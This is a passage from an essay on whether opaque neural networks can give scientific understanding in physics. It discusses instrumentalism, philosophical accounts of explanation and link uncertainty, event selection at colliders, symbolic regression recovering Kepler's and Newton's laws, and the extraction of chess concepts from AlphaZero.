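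In 2005 the Dutch philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a different test, which Krenn and Champion quote. Under this test, scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, meaning one whose characteristic consequences they can recognise "without performing exact calculations". The theory of the Z peak passes this test easily. A physicist who knows that every kind of decay adds to the width can see at once that a fourth neutrino would make the peak wider. The peak in visible decays would also be lower, because some of the decays would then be invisible. The physicist needs a calculation only to find the amounts, which are about 7 per cent wider and, for decays to quarks at LEP, 12 per cent lower. With ShellFlow, a physicist can only run the network and look at the result, and the network has no input for the number of neutrinos.

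A false theory can pass this test. Astronomers who used Ptolemy's model could see without calculation that Mars should be brightest when it appears to move backwards, because its smaller circle brings it closest to the Earth then. Intelligibility also depends on the skills of the scientists who use the theory, as de Regt and Dieks accept. So the test shows what scientists can do with a theory, but they still need evidence that it is true.

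### The case for prediction alone

Instrumentalists hold that theories are tools for prediction and need not describe a hidden reality. The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave a classic defence of a closely related view in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He argued that a physical theory summarises and classifies experimental laws. If it also had to explain what lies behind them, he thought, physics would depend on metaphysics, where people never agree. Karl Pearson took a similar position. In a 1911 preface quoted by Salmon, he calls science "a shorthand description" and "an economy of thought".

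History supports this view. In the 1820s, Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a glass surface reflects by treating light as a vibration in an elastic ether that fills all space. Physicists later abandoned that explanation but kept Fresnel's formulas, which still predict reflection and also follow from the modern theory of electromagnetism.

The requirement that premises be true makes this problem worse for Hempel and Oppenheim. They accept that an explanation was never correct if new evidence refutes its premises. Taken strictly, this means Newton never explained the tides, because in Einstein's general relativity gravity is not a force that acts instantly across space. Yet Newton's law still gives good tide tables. A natural reply is that approximately true premises can explain something, but philosophers then have to say how close to the truth is enough.

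Hong Qin, a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, has applied the instrumentalist view to machine learning. In SciTechDaily's *New Machine Learning Theory Raises Questions About the Very Nature of Science* (2021), Qin argues that "the ultimate goal of any scientist is prediction" and that a law may not be necessary. Qin concedes that someone who predicted an orbit perfectly without Newton's laws would in a sense understand less, but says they would lose nothing in practice.

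The statement accompanied a network that forecasts orbits, which Qin (2019), in *Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories*, describes in detail. Physicists can derive the motion of a planet from a Lagrangian far simpler than the Standard Model's, by requiring that its total along the path not change when the path shifts slightly. Qin's method divides time into steps and has a small network learn a function L_d of two successive positions. For positions x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, the requirement becomes

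∂/∂xᵢ [L_d(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) + L_d(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁)] = 0

Training adjusts the network until the left-hand side is close to zero all along the known orbits. To make a forecast, a program inserts two known positions and solves the equation for the third, then repeats this for each later step.

The network had two layers of 40 units and learned from the orbits of Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Ceres and Jupiter. It correctly predicted the paths of objects launched fast enough to leave the solar system, although all its training orbits were closed ellipses. An ellipse fitted to past positions could not extrapolate this well.

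But this result is weaker evidence against laws than Qin's comment that "there is no law of physics in the middle" suggests. The network has to satisfy an equation that is a general principle of physics, and Qin's paper states that the method assumes one. Qin also calculated the training orbits from Newton's laws instead of using observations. The network made small errors beyond about seven times the Earth's distance from the Sun, where it had no training data, while Newton's law has no such boundary. The network extrapolated well because Qin built the form of a theory into it and it only had to learn the content.

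Even some instrumentalists would reject a black box. Duhem wanted a small number of principles from which physicists could derive many experimental laws, and Pearson wanted economy of thought. A neural network with three million parameters that no one can interpret provides neither. Qin's position is more radical than theirs because it requires only correct predictions.

### What physicists would lose in practice

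Instrumentalists care about predictions, so they should give weight to the argument that explanations lead to better ones. Douglas makes this argument in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, describing explanation as a thinking tool that helps people generate new predictions.

Explanation helps physicists choose experiments. They ran LEP at the energy of the Z peak and also nearly 2 GeV to either side, where collisions produce far fewer Z bosons. Staying at the peak would have produced the most Z bosons, but physicists needed data from both sides to measure the width, and they knew from the theory what they could learn from the width. A program could have recommended the same energies, but only if someone had first given it the goal of measuring the width.

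Explanations also apply to cases that no one has recorded. The formula for Γ_f covers any particle that the Z can decay into, including undiscovered ones. An unknown particle lighter than half the Z mass (about 45 GeV) would widen the peak if the Z interacted with it strongly enough. The measured width therefore excluded many hypothetical particles that no detector could have recorded directly. A network trained on LEP collisions would reproduce the same width, but it would provide no basis for ruling those particles out.

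Third, without a theory we lose a way of knowing when to trust a forecast after conditions change. Physicists at LEP found that the collider's beam energy varied with the Moon. The same pull that causes the tides changed the length of the 27-kilometre ring by about a millimetre, enough to shift the beam energy by roughly 10 MeV. They had to correct for this shift to measure the Z mass with a final error of only 2.1 MeV. They could calculate the correction for any date from the known positions of the Sun and Moon.

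They later noticed a smaller disturbance that almost disappeared for a few hours each night. It came from electric trains, whose stray currents flowed along the beam pipe and affected the magnets. A network given the time of day could have learned the pattern and made good corrections. On a day without trains, it would still have applied the correction, while physicists who knew the cause would have known to leave it out.

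These are serious losses for a network like ShellFlow, but better training could reduce them. Engineers could give the network railway timetables, or train it on simulations with different numbers of neutrinos. Deutsch's oracle is right under all conditions by definition, so nobody would need an explanation to know when to trust it. The practical argument therefore shows that explanations are useful to people with imperfect predictors, but it can't show that a perfect predictor would leave out something of value.

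### Understanding as a goal in itself

Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen who uses AI to design experiments, expects that computers will probably soon find solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. In Krenn's view, physicists should not accept such a future, since their subject exists to make nature understandable from first principles. Krenn's name for it is the "dystopia of future science", though the right tools might let people avoid it. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports these views in its summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins.

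This is a claim about what physics is for, so no accuracy score can refute it. It is separate from the practical argument, because Qin and Krenn would still disagree if the oracle also chose the experiments, designed the equipment and never made a mistake. Physicists would then have everything they wanted on Qin's view, but on Krenn's they would have lost the reason for doing physics.

Hempel and Oppenheim can be quoted both for and against the view that explanation has value beyond prediction. They begin by calling the search for answers to "why" one of the foremost aims of rational inquiry. A few pages later, they write that explanation gets its importance from its predictive force, which lets people anticipate events and partly control their surroundings.

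Which view is more convincing depends partly on the field. Qin wants to predict how the hot gas in fusion reactors behaves, and a correct forecast could help keep a reactor running even if no one understood it. Harvard Magazine draws a similar contrast between industry, where it may be enough that a self-driving car doesn't crash, and physics, where researchers learn nothing new from a pattern they don't understand.

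Unlike in fusion, hardly anyone outside physics needs the predictions made in collider physics, such as how many muon pairs will have a mass of 91 GeV. Physicists predict that number mainly to test a theory or to look for something the theory leaves out, so most of these forecasts would lose their purpose if physicists stopped caring about the theory. Qin's argument is therefore much weaker for particle collisions than for reactors, even if Qin is right that prediction is all that matters in practice.

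That does not prove that understanding is valuable in itself, since someone could conclude instead that collider physics is not worth its cost. But anyone who thinks discovering the Higgs boson was worth the effort, and does not expect a technology to come from it, already values something besides useful predictions.

### Whether quantum mechanics meets the standard

Krenn's standard may be too strict for existing physics. The Standard Model rests on quantum mechanics, and physicists have disagreed for a century about what quantum mechanics describes. Richard Feynman, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the quantum theory of electromagnetism, said in a 1964 lecture that nobody understands quantum mechanics.

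From the table of widths, physicists can calculate that about 3.4 per cent of Z bosons decay into two muons. They cannot explain why a particular Z did so when most others decay into quarks, and in the standard version of the theory there is no further reason. Hempel and Oppenheim restricted their essay to laws without chance. Hempel later allowed statistical explanations, but only if they made the event highly probable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. By that rule, no one can explain any individual Z's decay into muons.

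Salmon rejects the rule that an explanation must make the outcome likely. Some soldiers who watched a nuclear test at close range in 1957 later developed leukaemia. Their risk was well below 1 in 100, but much higher than other people's. Salmon argues that the radiation explains their illness because it raised the probability. In the same way, a Z boson can help explain a muon pair at 91 GeV, even though most Z bosons decay into something else.

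Salmon's own account has trouble with quantum theory too, because it relies on causes that travel from one place to another. A quark and an antiquark can produce a muon pair through a Z or through a photon. Physicists add the two amplitudes before squaring them:

|A_Z + A_γ|² = |A_Z|² + |A_γ|² + 2 Re(A_Z* A_γ)

The last term depends on both routes. It is small at the centre of the peak but important on either side, where it produces much of the difference between the numbers of forward and backward muons. Physicists use this difference to determine the weak mixing angle. In that region, the theory gives no basis for saying whether a Z or a photon caused a single muon pair. Saying that the Z explains the muons is a very good approximation at the peak, but it becomes steadily worse further away.

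Quantum mechanics does well by the other criteria. It unifies a wide range of phenomena, from the colours of hot gases to the widths of particles. It also passes de Regt's test for trained physicists, who can predict without calculation that a shorter lifetime means a wider peak. But physicists have no agreed picture of what happens between the collision and the detector.

Physicists have accepted this gap because the predictions are so good, so an instrumentalist can fairly ask why they should hold a network to a higher standard. But physicists can still reason with quantum mechanics. They can derive the width of the Z from a few assumptions, change one of them and see what follows. Quantum mechanics meets Krenn's standard, and ShellFlow does not, if understanding from first principles requires only that people can derive the phenomena from a few principles and reason with them. If it also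 requires agreement about what the principles describe, quantum physics has failed the standard since the 1920s.

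## Whether an opaque model can give understanding

Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics describes, but they can still reason with it. They often can't do this with a neural network, even though they know exactly what it computes. Mathematics and code specify a network completely, so the main limit on predicting its behaviour is how well people can make sense of it, as Nguyen argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Philosophers of science disagree about whether such a model can still help people understand the world.

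### What physicists may not know about a network

In 2018, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek trained a network on simulated collisions to recognise electron pairs from a Z′, a hypothetical relative of the Z boson. Boge and de Regt use this network as one of their main examples in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*. The network did not receive the invariant mass of the pairs as an input. It learned to separate the signal from the background very well, but its success alone did not show how it did so.

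The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the best-known definition of opacity. As Duede explains in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), a process is opaque in this sense if a scientist can't know everything about it that matters for the claims based on it. No one could follow all the multiplications the Z′ network does to score an event, or the hundreds of random choices about radiation, hadrons and decays that an event generator may make to produce a single collision.

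Kathleen Creel, another philosopher, separates three things people might want to know about a program. The functional level is the rule that turns inputs into outputs. For the Z′ network, this might be "calculate the mass of the pair and check whether it is near the peak". The structural level is how the code or the network's parameters carry out that rule. The run level is what happened when the program ran on a particular computer with particular data, including any hardware faults. According to *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Creel holds that researchers can often make a model transparent enough for their purposes, using methods that depend on which level is opaque.

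Boge distinguishes between not knowing how a network learns and works and not knowing what it has learned. Researchers can investigate the two separately. Chang and colleagues found out what their network had learned without examining its parameters, by a method they called data planing. They gave each event a weight

w(m) = C / N(m)

where N(m) is the number of events with pair mass m and C is a constant. The weighted number of events, N(m) × w(m), is then C at every mass, so the peak disappears and the mass no longer helps to tell signal from background.

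For a Z′ that interacts equally with left-handed and right-handed particles, the network then failed almost completely. For a Z′ that interacts only with left-handed particles, it kept some of its ability until the researchers also removed information about the electrons' angles. The network had therefore relied on the invariant mass in both cases, and in the second case also on the angles.

The table compares the network with an event generator.

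| What someone might want to know | Event generator | Z′ network |
|---|---|---|
| Every step of one calculation | Too many steps to follow | Too many steps to follow |
| The overall rule | Programmers chose it | Training produced it, and no one wrote it down |
| How the program carries out the rule | Readable in the code | Spread over many parameters |
| Which physics the output depends on | Known equations and fitted models | Known only from tests such as planing |

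An event generator is therefore opaque in Humphreys' sense, but physicists know which laws it contains because they put them there. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* makes the same point about computer simulations in general. The fitted parts of a generator are less clear, since the settings for hadronisation may compensate for errors in the parton shower. But physicists know which formula each setting belongs to, whereas a network's parameters don't stand for anything when training begins.

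### Sullivan's argument that evidence matters more

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that opacity is not the main obstacle. In a passage that Beisbart quotes, Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, writes that "model simplicity and transparency are not needed for understanding phenomena". The argument has roughly three premises:

1. People can understand a phenomenon with a model without knowing how someone built the model.
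2. The opacity of a network is mostly ignorance of this kind.
3. Without evidence that connects a model to the world, the model shows at most how a phenomenon could come about.

Sullivan concludes that the main obstacle is a lack of such evidence, which she calls link uncertainty.

Sullivan supports the first premise with the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed counters of two colours on a board and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own colour. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours produced strongly separated areas. Someone can learn how segregation might arise without knowing whether Schelling used a checkerboard or a computer, or which programming language. To find out whether real cities became segregated this way, researchers need evidence about how people choose where to live.

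The example supports the first premise well but not the second. Everyone who uses Schelling's model knows the rule for moving a counter, so the model is opaque to them only at Creel's structural level. For most networks, the rule is unknown. Chang and colleagues needed a separate experiment to discover that their network depended on the mass.

Räz and Beisbart replied to Sullivan that her cases show only how a phenomenon could come about, whereas explaining it requires knowing how it actually does. One of her examples is Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from health records. Doctors could learn from it that certain entries in a record go with a certain disease, but not why a particular patient was ill.

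A formula for the light of hydrogen shows that good evidence for a model does not make it an explanation. In the late nineteenth century, physicists knew that the wavelengths λ of this light follow

1/λ = R (1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

where n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers and R is a constant, about 1.097 × 10⁷ per metre. For n₁ = 2 and n₂ = 3, the formula gives 656 nanometres, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. The evidence connecting the formula to real hydrogen was excellent, so link uncertainty was low, but no one could explain why the formula worked. In 1913, Niels Bohr derived it from a model of the atom in which the electron can have only certain energies, and calculated R from the electron's mass and charge and Planck's constant.

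Philosophers call such a formula a phenomenological model, because it describes what happens without describing what causes it. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen 2025; published in Synthese in March 2026) applies this category to machine-learning models and questions Sullivan's comparison of them with simple models like Schelling's. The category fits ShellFlow better than Sullivan's comparison does. ShellFlow's developers have good evidence that it matches recorded collisions, but it contains no stated rule like Schelling's that could turn out to be the actual cause.

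### Whether the network contains an explanation

In a 2025 paper, Beisbart considers a scientist who has trained a network, trusts its predictions and knows little else about it. To understand why a prediction came true, the scientist would still need an explanation that is at least roughly correct. They would also have to accept it for good reasons and be able to use it to work out what would happen in similar cases.

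Beisbart then writes the network's prediction as an argument. For the Z′ network, it might be:

1. The two electrons have these momenta.
2. Events with these momenta come from a Z′ with the probability that the network's function gives.
3. Therefore this event comes from a Z′ with a probability of 90 per cent.

This is much like the argument by which an accurate network nearly met Hempel and Oppenheim's standard for an explanation. Beisbart allows that the second premise might break down into laws or causes, but the scientist doesn't know whether it does. By contrast, the second premise of an event generator's argument breaks down into the equations that programmers put into the generator.

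A scientist in this position could still believe that the network contains the right explanation. Beisbart compares this to trusting that a friend knows where a party is. Such trust can be reasonable, but the scientist still doesn't know the explanation, just as someone who trusts the friend still doesn't know how to get to the party.

Physicists could use the network to answer questions about similar cases, for example by changing an electron's energy and running the network again to see how the score changes. Beisbart argues that any understanding this showed would belong to the person and the computer together, and only if the network contained an explanation in the first place. A physicist who has run the network thousands of times might learn to guess its answers, which Beisbart counts as some understanding of how things are connected, but not of why they happen.

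The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook are more optimistic, arguing that partly understanding an accurate, complex model can give people a better grasp of the world than fully understanding a simple, inaccurate one. Boge and de Regt accept this for some models but say the argument fails when a model becomes completely unintelligible. ShellFlow falls between these cases, because its developers have found an internal direction that moves the Z peak but can't yet read a law from the network.

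Researchers can also learn about causes by running a model with different inputs. In one climate study, a model trained on temperature records reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included human influences such as greenhouse gases. Beisbart accepts that this can identify part of a cause. But the method works only if changing one input leaves the other causes unchanged, and researchers already need to know a good deal about the right explanation to check that. Beisbart describes a similar limit as "explanation in, explanation out", using the example of a network that recovered Newton's law of gravity after researchers had built two of Newton's other laws into it.

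This reply to Sullivan is convincing for individual predictions. But it does not show that an opaque network is useless to someone looking for an explanation, because the scientist in Beisbart's example stops once the prediction is made.

### Discoveries that begin with an opaque output

Philosophers have long separated the context of discovery, in which scientists arrive at an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is correct. Duede uses this distinction to argue that a network's opacity causes trouble only if scientists treat its output as a finding in its own right. The opacity doesn't matter if the output only suggests where to look and scientists justify the result by other means.

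The clearest of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a whole number called the signature, which they calculate by algebra, was connected to the geometry of the space around a knot. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so a connection was likely. They then calculated how strongly each measurement affected the network's error and found that three mattered most. From these three, they defined a new quantity, the slope. Their first conjecture about it failed for some specially constructed knots, but they proved a revised version:

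|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

Here K is the knot, σ(K) is its signature (not a cross section), vol(K) is the volume of the surrounding space, inj(K) measures how narrow that space becomes, and c is a constant. Anyone can check the proof without knowing that a network was involved.

Duede's second case is about aftershocks, the smaller earthquakes that follow a large one. A network predicted their locations with an AUC of 0.85, while the best available theory reached 0.583, barely better than guessing. Geophysicists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress in the ground accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions, which gave them a reason to add those quantities to their theory. This evidence is weaker than a proof, because the improved theory still has to be tested against real aftershocks, but that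 test doesn't depend on how the network works.

Bohr's model of the atom fits this pattern too. The formula for hydrogen's light explained nothing, but it gave Bohr a precise result to derive.

### Selecting events

A search for the Z′ seems to fit Duede's account well. The network selects promising events, and physicists then look for a peak in the mass spectrum of those events. The peak justifies the claim of discovery, and the network only helps physicists find the peak.

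But the network can also create a peak. Suppose 100,000 background events are spread evenly over ten ranges of mass. The network keeps 1 per cent of the events in nine ranges but 3 per cent in the tenth, because it has learned that Z′ pairs have that mass. It then selects 100 events in each of the nine ranges and 300 in the tenth. Random variation in a count of 100 is about 10, so the excess would look like overwhelming evidence of a Z′ even if none existed.

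Physicists therefore need to know whether the network uses the mass. In its anomaly search, ATLAS left the masses it planned to examine out of the network's input. This makes it less likely that the network uses them but may not prevent it, since the Z′ network learned to use the mass without receiving it. Physicists can check directly by applying the selection to background-only events and looking for a peak. They have to find out something about what the network has learned, but they can do this without following its calculation.

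To measure a cross section, physicists also need the selection's efficiency. If the simulation gives an efficiency of 50 per cent and the true value is 45 per cent, the measured cross section comes out 10 per cent too low. The network's output is then part of the justification for the measurement. Sullivan's advice is useful here because physicists can get evidence about the link between the network and the detector by testing the efficiency on known particles, such as the Z, in recorded data. They don't need the network to explain anything, so Beisbart's objection does not apply.

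### A forecast with no theory behind it

Suppose a network trained on data from several colliders forecasts that a much more powerful collider, not yet built, will produce far more events with six muons than the Standard Model predicts. No theory accounts for the predicted excess.

Duede's argument helps little here, because the forecast is itself the claim that needs justifying and physicists have no other evidence for it. They could treat it only as a suggestion about where to look. That is reasonable when looking takes little effort, as it did for the knots and the aftershocks, but a new collider would cost billions. Duede says that opacity also matters when people base high-stakes decisions on a network's output, and the decision to build a collider would surely be one of these.

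Sullivan and Beisbart would also be cautious. Sullivan would want more evidence for the network, such as successful forecasts at energies outside its training data, while Beisbart would want to know how the network uses the information about the collisions.

Their views would differ if someone built the machine and found the extra muons. Link uncertainty would be much lower, at least for this forecast, but physicists would still not know why the muons appeared. Sullivan could answer that the evidence has to show which features of the collisions matter, not just that the forecast was right. But to find those features, physicists would have to study what the network had learned, which is close to what Räz and Beisbart ask for.

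### Discovering something without the concepts for it

Boge and de Regt consider cases where physicists examine a network and still can't make sense of what they find. They build on de Regt's view that scientists understand a phenomenon through a theory they can reason with. Theories consist of concepts, so if a network relies on features people have no concept for, physicists may be unable to turn its success into a theory.

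Planing shows why this could happen. Chang and colleagues could remove the mass from their data because they already knew what mass was. Boge and de Regt point out that the other histograms changed only slightly, so without the concept of mass, physicists might not have noticed that anything was missing. If a network relied on an unfamiliar quantity, physicists would have no obvious candidate to remove.

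Their evidence that networks form concepts of their own comes mostly from images. Bau and colleagues (2018) studied a network that generates pictures of scenes such as churches. No one had trained it specifically to draw trees, but some of its units were active where trees appeared. As the researchers switched off more of these units, more of the trees disappeared. Boge has argued elsewhere that networks may only imitate having concepts, but the practical problem for physicists would be much the same either way.

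Other experiments suggest that networks can use features people would never choose. When researchers added faint noise to a picture of a panda, people still saw a panda, but a network classified it as a gibbon, with more confidence than it had in its original answer. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) later built a training set in which the only useful features were ones that such small changes can destroy. A network trained on it still did well on ordinary pictures, so these fragile features carry real information.

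Boge and de Regt compare the concepts a neural network might learn to "grue", a property from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and no one does. It is hard to say what makes "green" a better concept, even though people find "grue" absurd. If science progressed faster with concepts like "grue", people might have to accept them.

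This is possible in physics, but the evidence is weak so far. In the Z′ network, planing identified the invariant mass and the angles of the electrons, which physicists have used for decades. In the jet network that Neeraj and Sarkar examined, no single feature passed all their tests. That network might use concepts that no one knows, or have no stable concepts.

Physicists have also discovered things before they had the concepts to understand them. By the early 1960s, they had found dozens of new hadrons, but they didn't propose quarks, which explained them, until 1964. While they looked for a theory, they could measure each hadron's mass, charge and decays, but they might not know which properties of a neural network to measure.

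Boge and de Regt are more sceptical about networks that find new phenomena without any theory. In one test, an autoencoder trained on ordinary jets could pick out top-quark jets as unusual, even when up to 10 per cent of its training jets came from top quarks. Finke and colleagues (2021) reversed the task by training an autoencoder on top-quark jets and using it to look for ordinary ones. It did worse than random choice, because ordinary jets are simpler and the network could reconstruct them well without having trained on them. The autoencoder in the first test had therefore picked out top-quark jets because they were complicated, not because they were unfamiliar.

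Boge and de Regt conclude that such methods become reliable only if physicists have some idea of what they are looking for. They see an advantage in this, because physicists are more likely to understand a phenomenon if a theory guided the search for it. But the discovery is then less of a surprise. Their argument applies best to autoencoders and less well to the CMS methods that compare two samples of recorded events without a model of the new particle.

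### Whether human understanding is the right demand

The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz thinks that scientists should stop expecting to understand what machines learn. His main example in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (Schwartz, 2022) is the recognition of top quarks. Physicists used to look for signs they understood, such as a W boson among the decay products, but networks trained on simulated jets do significantly better. Researchers can extract a few familiar quantities from such a network, but Schwartz argues that the network always does better than those quantities alone, and that its value lies in this difference.

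Schwartz expects the difference to grow. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while the largest language model in the article had 540 billion parameters. But by Schwartz's rough estimate, such models were growing about tenfold a year, while the brains of human ancestors took ten million years to triple. Schwartz sees no reason to expect machines to be able to explain everything to people, just as people don't expect to teach calculus to a cat.

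Schwartz thinks machines may understand physics better than people do, and looks forward to reading their papers even when they go beyond what a person can follow. This differs from Qin's view that prediction is the only goal.

In a reply titled *On interpretability in AI* (2022), the physicist Anna Golubeva wrote, "I maximally disagree". Golubeva objects that physicists and others adopted these networks despite obvious weaknesses, such as unexpected failures. Wetzel and colleagues likewise argue that physicists need to interpret networks to find errors and to make sure predictions rest on meaningful patterns rather than faults in the data.

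Neeraj and Sarkar's jet network relied partly on particle masses, which a real detector can't measure as precisely as the simulation provides them. So part of a network's advantage over familiar quantities may come from details of the simulation, and physicists can't tell how much without investigating what the network has learned. Schwartz's argument holds only if the part of the performance no one can interpret reflects real physics.

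The comparison with cats is also weaker than it looks because people, unlike cats, can write things down, and they have repeatedly extended what they can understand by inventing better notation. Schwartz gives the example of Feynman diagrams, simple drawings that stand for terms in an amplitude. What physicists can understand therefore depends partly on their tools, so the number of synapses in a brain doesn't show where the limit is.

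Krenn and colleagues take nearly the opposite view to Schwartz's. In 2022, they proposed a test in which a machine explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions each separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, the machine counts as understanding the theory. Barman and colleagues (2024) suggested testing understanding by asking what happens, why it happens and what would happen if something changed. Schwartz objects that a machine might understand something but be unable to teach it to people, because its way of thinking could be too different from theirs.

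That objection may be right about what machines can understand, but physicists who themselves want to understand collisions would still need the explanation. The test can't be used on a network like ShellFlow, because it produces only lists of energies and directions. Boge and de Regt expect that researchers will combine such networks with language models, which could answer the referee's questions. The answers would help only if they described what the network had learned, and physicists would need a separate way to check that.

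## Getting equations and concepts out of machines

A formula taken from a network is easier to check than an explanation in words, because anyone can calculate with it and compare the results with data.

### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits data or reproduces a network's output. In ordinary curve fitting, someone chooses a formula and a program adjusts its constants, but here the program also varies the formula, which it builds from variables, constants and operations such as multiplication.

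M symbols can form M^L strings of length L, so ten symbols give ten billion strings of length ten. The program can't improve a formula by small steps, the way training improves a network, because there is nothing halfway between a plus sign and a square root. Many programs imitate evolution instead. They start with random formulas, change a symbol or swap parts between two of them, and keep the ones that fit the data best for their length.

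Kepler's relation between a planet's distance from the Sun and its period is a small example. Suppose the program receives the distances R of six planets, in units of the Earth's distance, and their periods T in years. For Jupiter, R is 5.203 and T is 11.86. The table shows four candidate equations. Every variable, constant and operation on the right-hand side counts as one symbol, and the error E is the average squared relative error.

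| Formula | Symbols | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = R | 1 | 0.20 | – |
| T = 0.905 × R | 3 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| T = R × √R | 4 | 0.0000003 | 13 |
| T = 1.0001 × R × √R | 6 | 0.0000003 | 0.01 |

The score measures how much each extra symbol improves the fit:

score = log(E_previous/E) / (L − L_previous)

The third formula is Kepler's law, and it has by far the highest score. The fourth fits very slightly better, but only because its extra constant fits some of the rounding error in the data. A program that minimized error alone would choose the fourth formula, and then ever longer ones.

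The search was easy here because someone had already identified distance and period as the relevant quantities and included the square root among the operations. If the program had been given the planets' diameters instead of their distances, it would still have returned its best formula, but that formula would not have been a law.

### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used this method to recover the law of gravity from real data. They took the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from a NASA database, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained on the first 30 years and used the last three for checking.

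Searching for a formula directly in the orbits would have taken far too long, so they trained a network first. It calculates the acceleration of body i as

aᵢ = (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ f_θ(mᵢ, mⱼ, rᵢⱼ)

Here rᵢⱼ is the displacement between bodies i and j, and f_θ is a small neural network that computes the force between them. The masses mᵢ were also unknown, so training adjusted them along with the parameters θ, with the Sun's mass fixed at 1. Lemos and colleagues then took 500 input-output pairs from f_θ and searched for a formula that reproduced them. The best one was equivalent to Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to mᵢmⱼ/r².

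When they re-estimated the masses with this formula, the results matched the true masses almost perfectly. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from. This is a strong argument for extracting formulas, even for someone who cares only about prediction. The network is reliable only for distances and masses like those in its training data, whereas Newton's law also describes the motion of stars in a galaxy.

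The same kind of search gave Vafa and colleagues a different wrong formula for each sample of their simulated solar systems. The main reason is probably that their transformer had no part that was required to act as a force. Lemos and colleagues built in such a part by assuming that forces act between pairs of bodies, that each body has one number that works as its mass, and that acceleration is force divided by mass (Newton's second law). They also made the forces on the two bodies in each pair equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. They gave the network only relative positions and rotated the orbits at random during training so that it would not learn a preferred direction.

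These assumptions left only the force's dependence on two masses and a distance to be found. That is still a real result, since the data were noisy and nobody supplied the masses. But Newton had to work out the other two laws as well. Lemos and colleagues accept that no one can discover a theory without some such assumptions, and they present the method as a tool for scientists who already have a framework.

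### Formulas for collisions

In particle physics, researchers have mostly used symbolic regression to summarise calculations. Butter, Plehn and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Formula*, looked for the best quantity to measure in order to detect a new interaction of strength c. If p(x|c) is the probability of an event x, the most sensitive quantity for small c is

t(x) = ∂ log p(x|c)/∂c, evaluated at c = 0

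Physicists can calculate t for each simulated event because they know the amplitude behind it, but they usually can't write t as a simple function of what a detector measures. A neural network can learn that function, but only in a form that nobody can read. Butter, Plehn and colleagues searched for a formula instead.

One test concerned Higgs bosons produced with two jets, and an interaction that would treat matter and antimatter differently. Physicists already knew that the angle Δφ between the jets, measured around the beam, would reveal such an interaction. The search returned formulas built from the sine of Δφ and the jets' transverse momenta. This confirmed that the method works and showed how to combine the angle with the momenta.

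Bendavid, Conde and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the angles of the leptons from W and Z decays, in *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression*. They first checked that it could recover known formulas for simple collisions, then found short formulas for how the angular pattern changes with the lepton pair's momentum, direction and mass. Physicists normally need long simulations to calculate this pattern, and the formulas agreed with the simulations within their uncertainties.

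In both studies, the researchers chose the variables and the data came from the Standard Model, so the formulas could not contain a law that physicists did not already know. The formulas are useful in the same way as surrogates, but they also let a physicist see which quantities matter and what happens when one becomes large.

Finding a new law inside ShellFlow would be much harder. Each event involves many energies and angles, and no part of the network represents a force or an amplitude. To use the method of Lemos and colleagues, a researcher would first have to decide what such a part should be, which is much of the work of inventing a theory.

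### Learning from AlphaZero

If a network's knowledge doesn't fit into a short formula, people might still learn it from examples. Krenn and colleagues discuss this possibility in the 2022 paper where they proposed testing machines with a student and a referee. They distinguish three ways a machine could help people understand nature. It could work as a "computational microscope" that shows what no experiment can, such as the motion of every atom in a virus. It could inspire people by producing a surprising result that they then explain. Or it could be an "agent of understanding", which finds the explanation itself and passes it on to people. Krenn and colleagues knew of no machine that had done this.

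The best test of whether people can learn new concepts from a network comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing itself, without human games, and plays better than any person. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that strong players did not already have.

They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's internal numbers, much as the developers of ShellFlow did for the Z boson. AlphaZero examines many possible continuations before it moves. For each position they studied, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones and looked for a direction that satisfies

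v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the internal numbers for the preferred continuation and a worse one. Among the directions that met this condition, they favoured those with few non-zero entries.

The first filter kept only candidate concepts that could be taught to another network. For each concept, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because directions from human games could describe those concepts at least as well as directions from AlphaZero's games.

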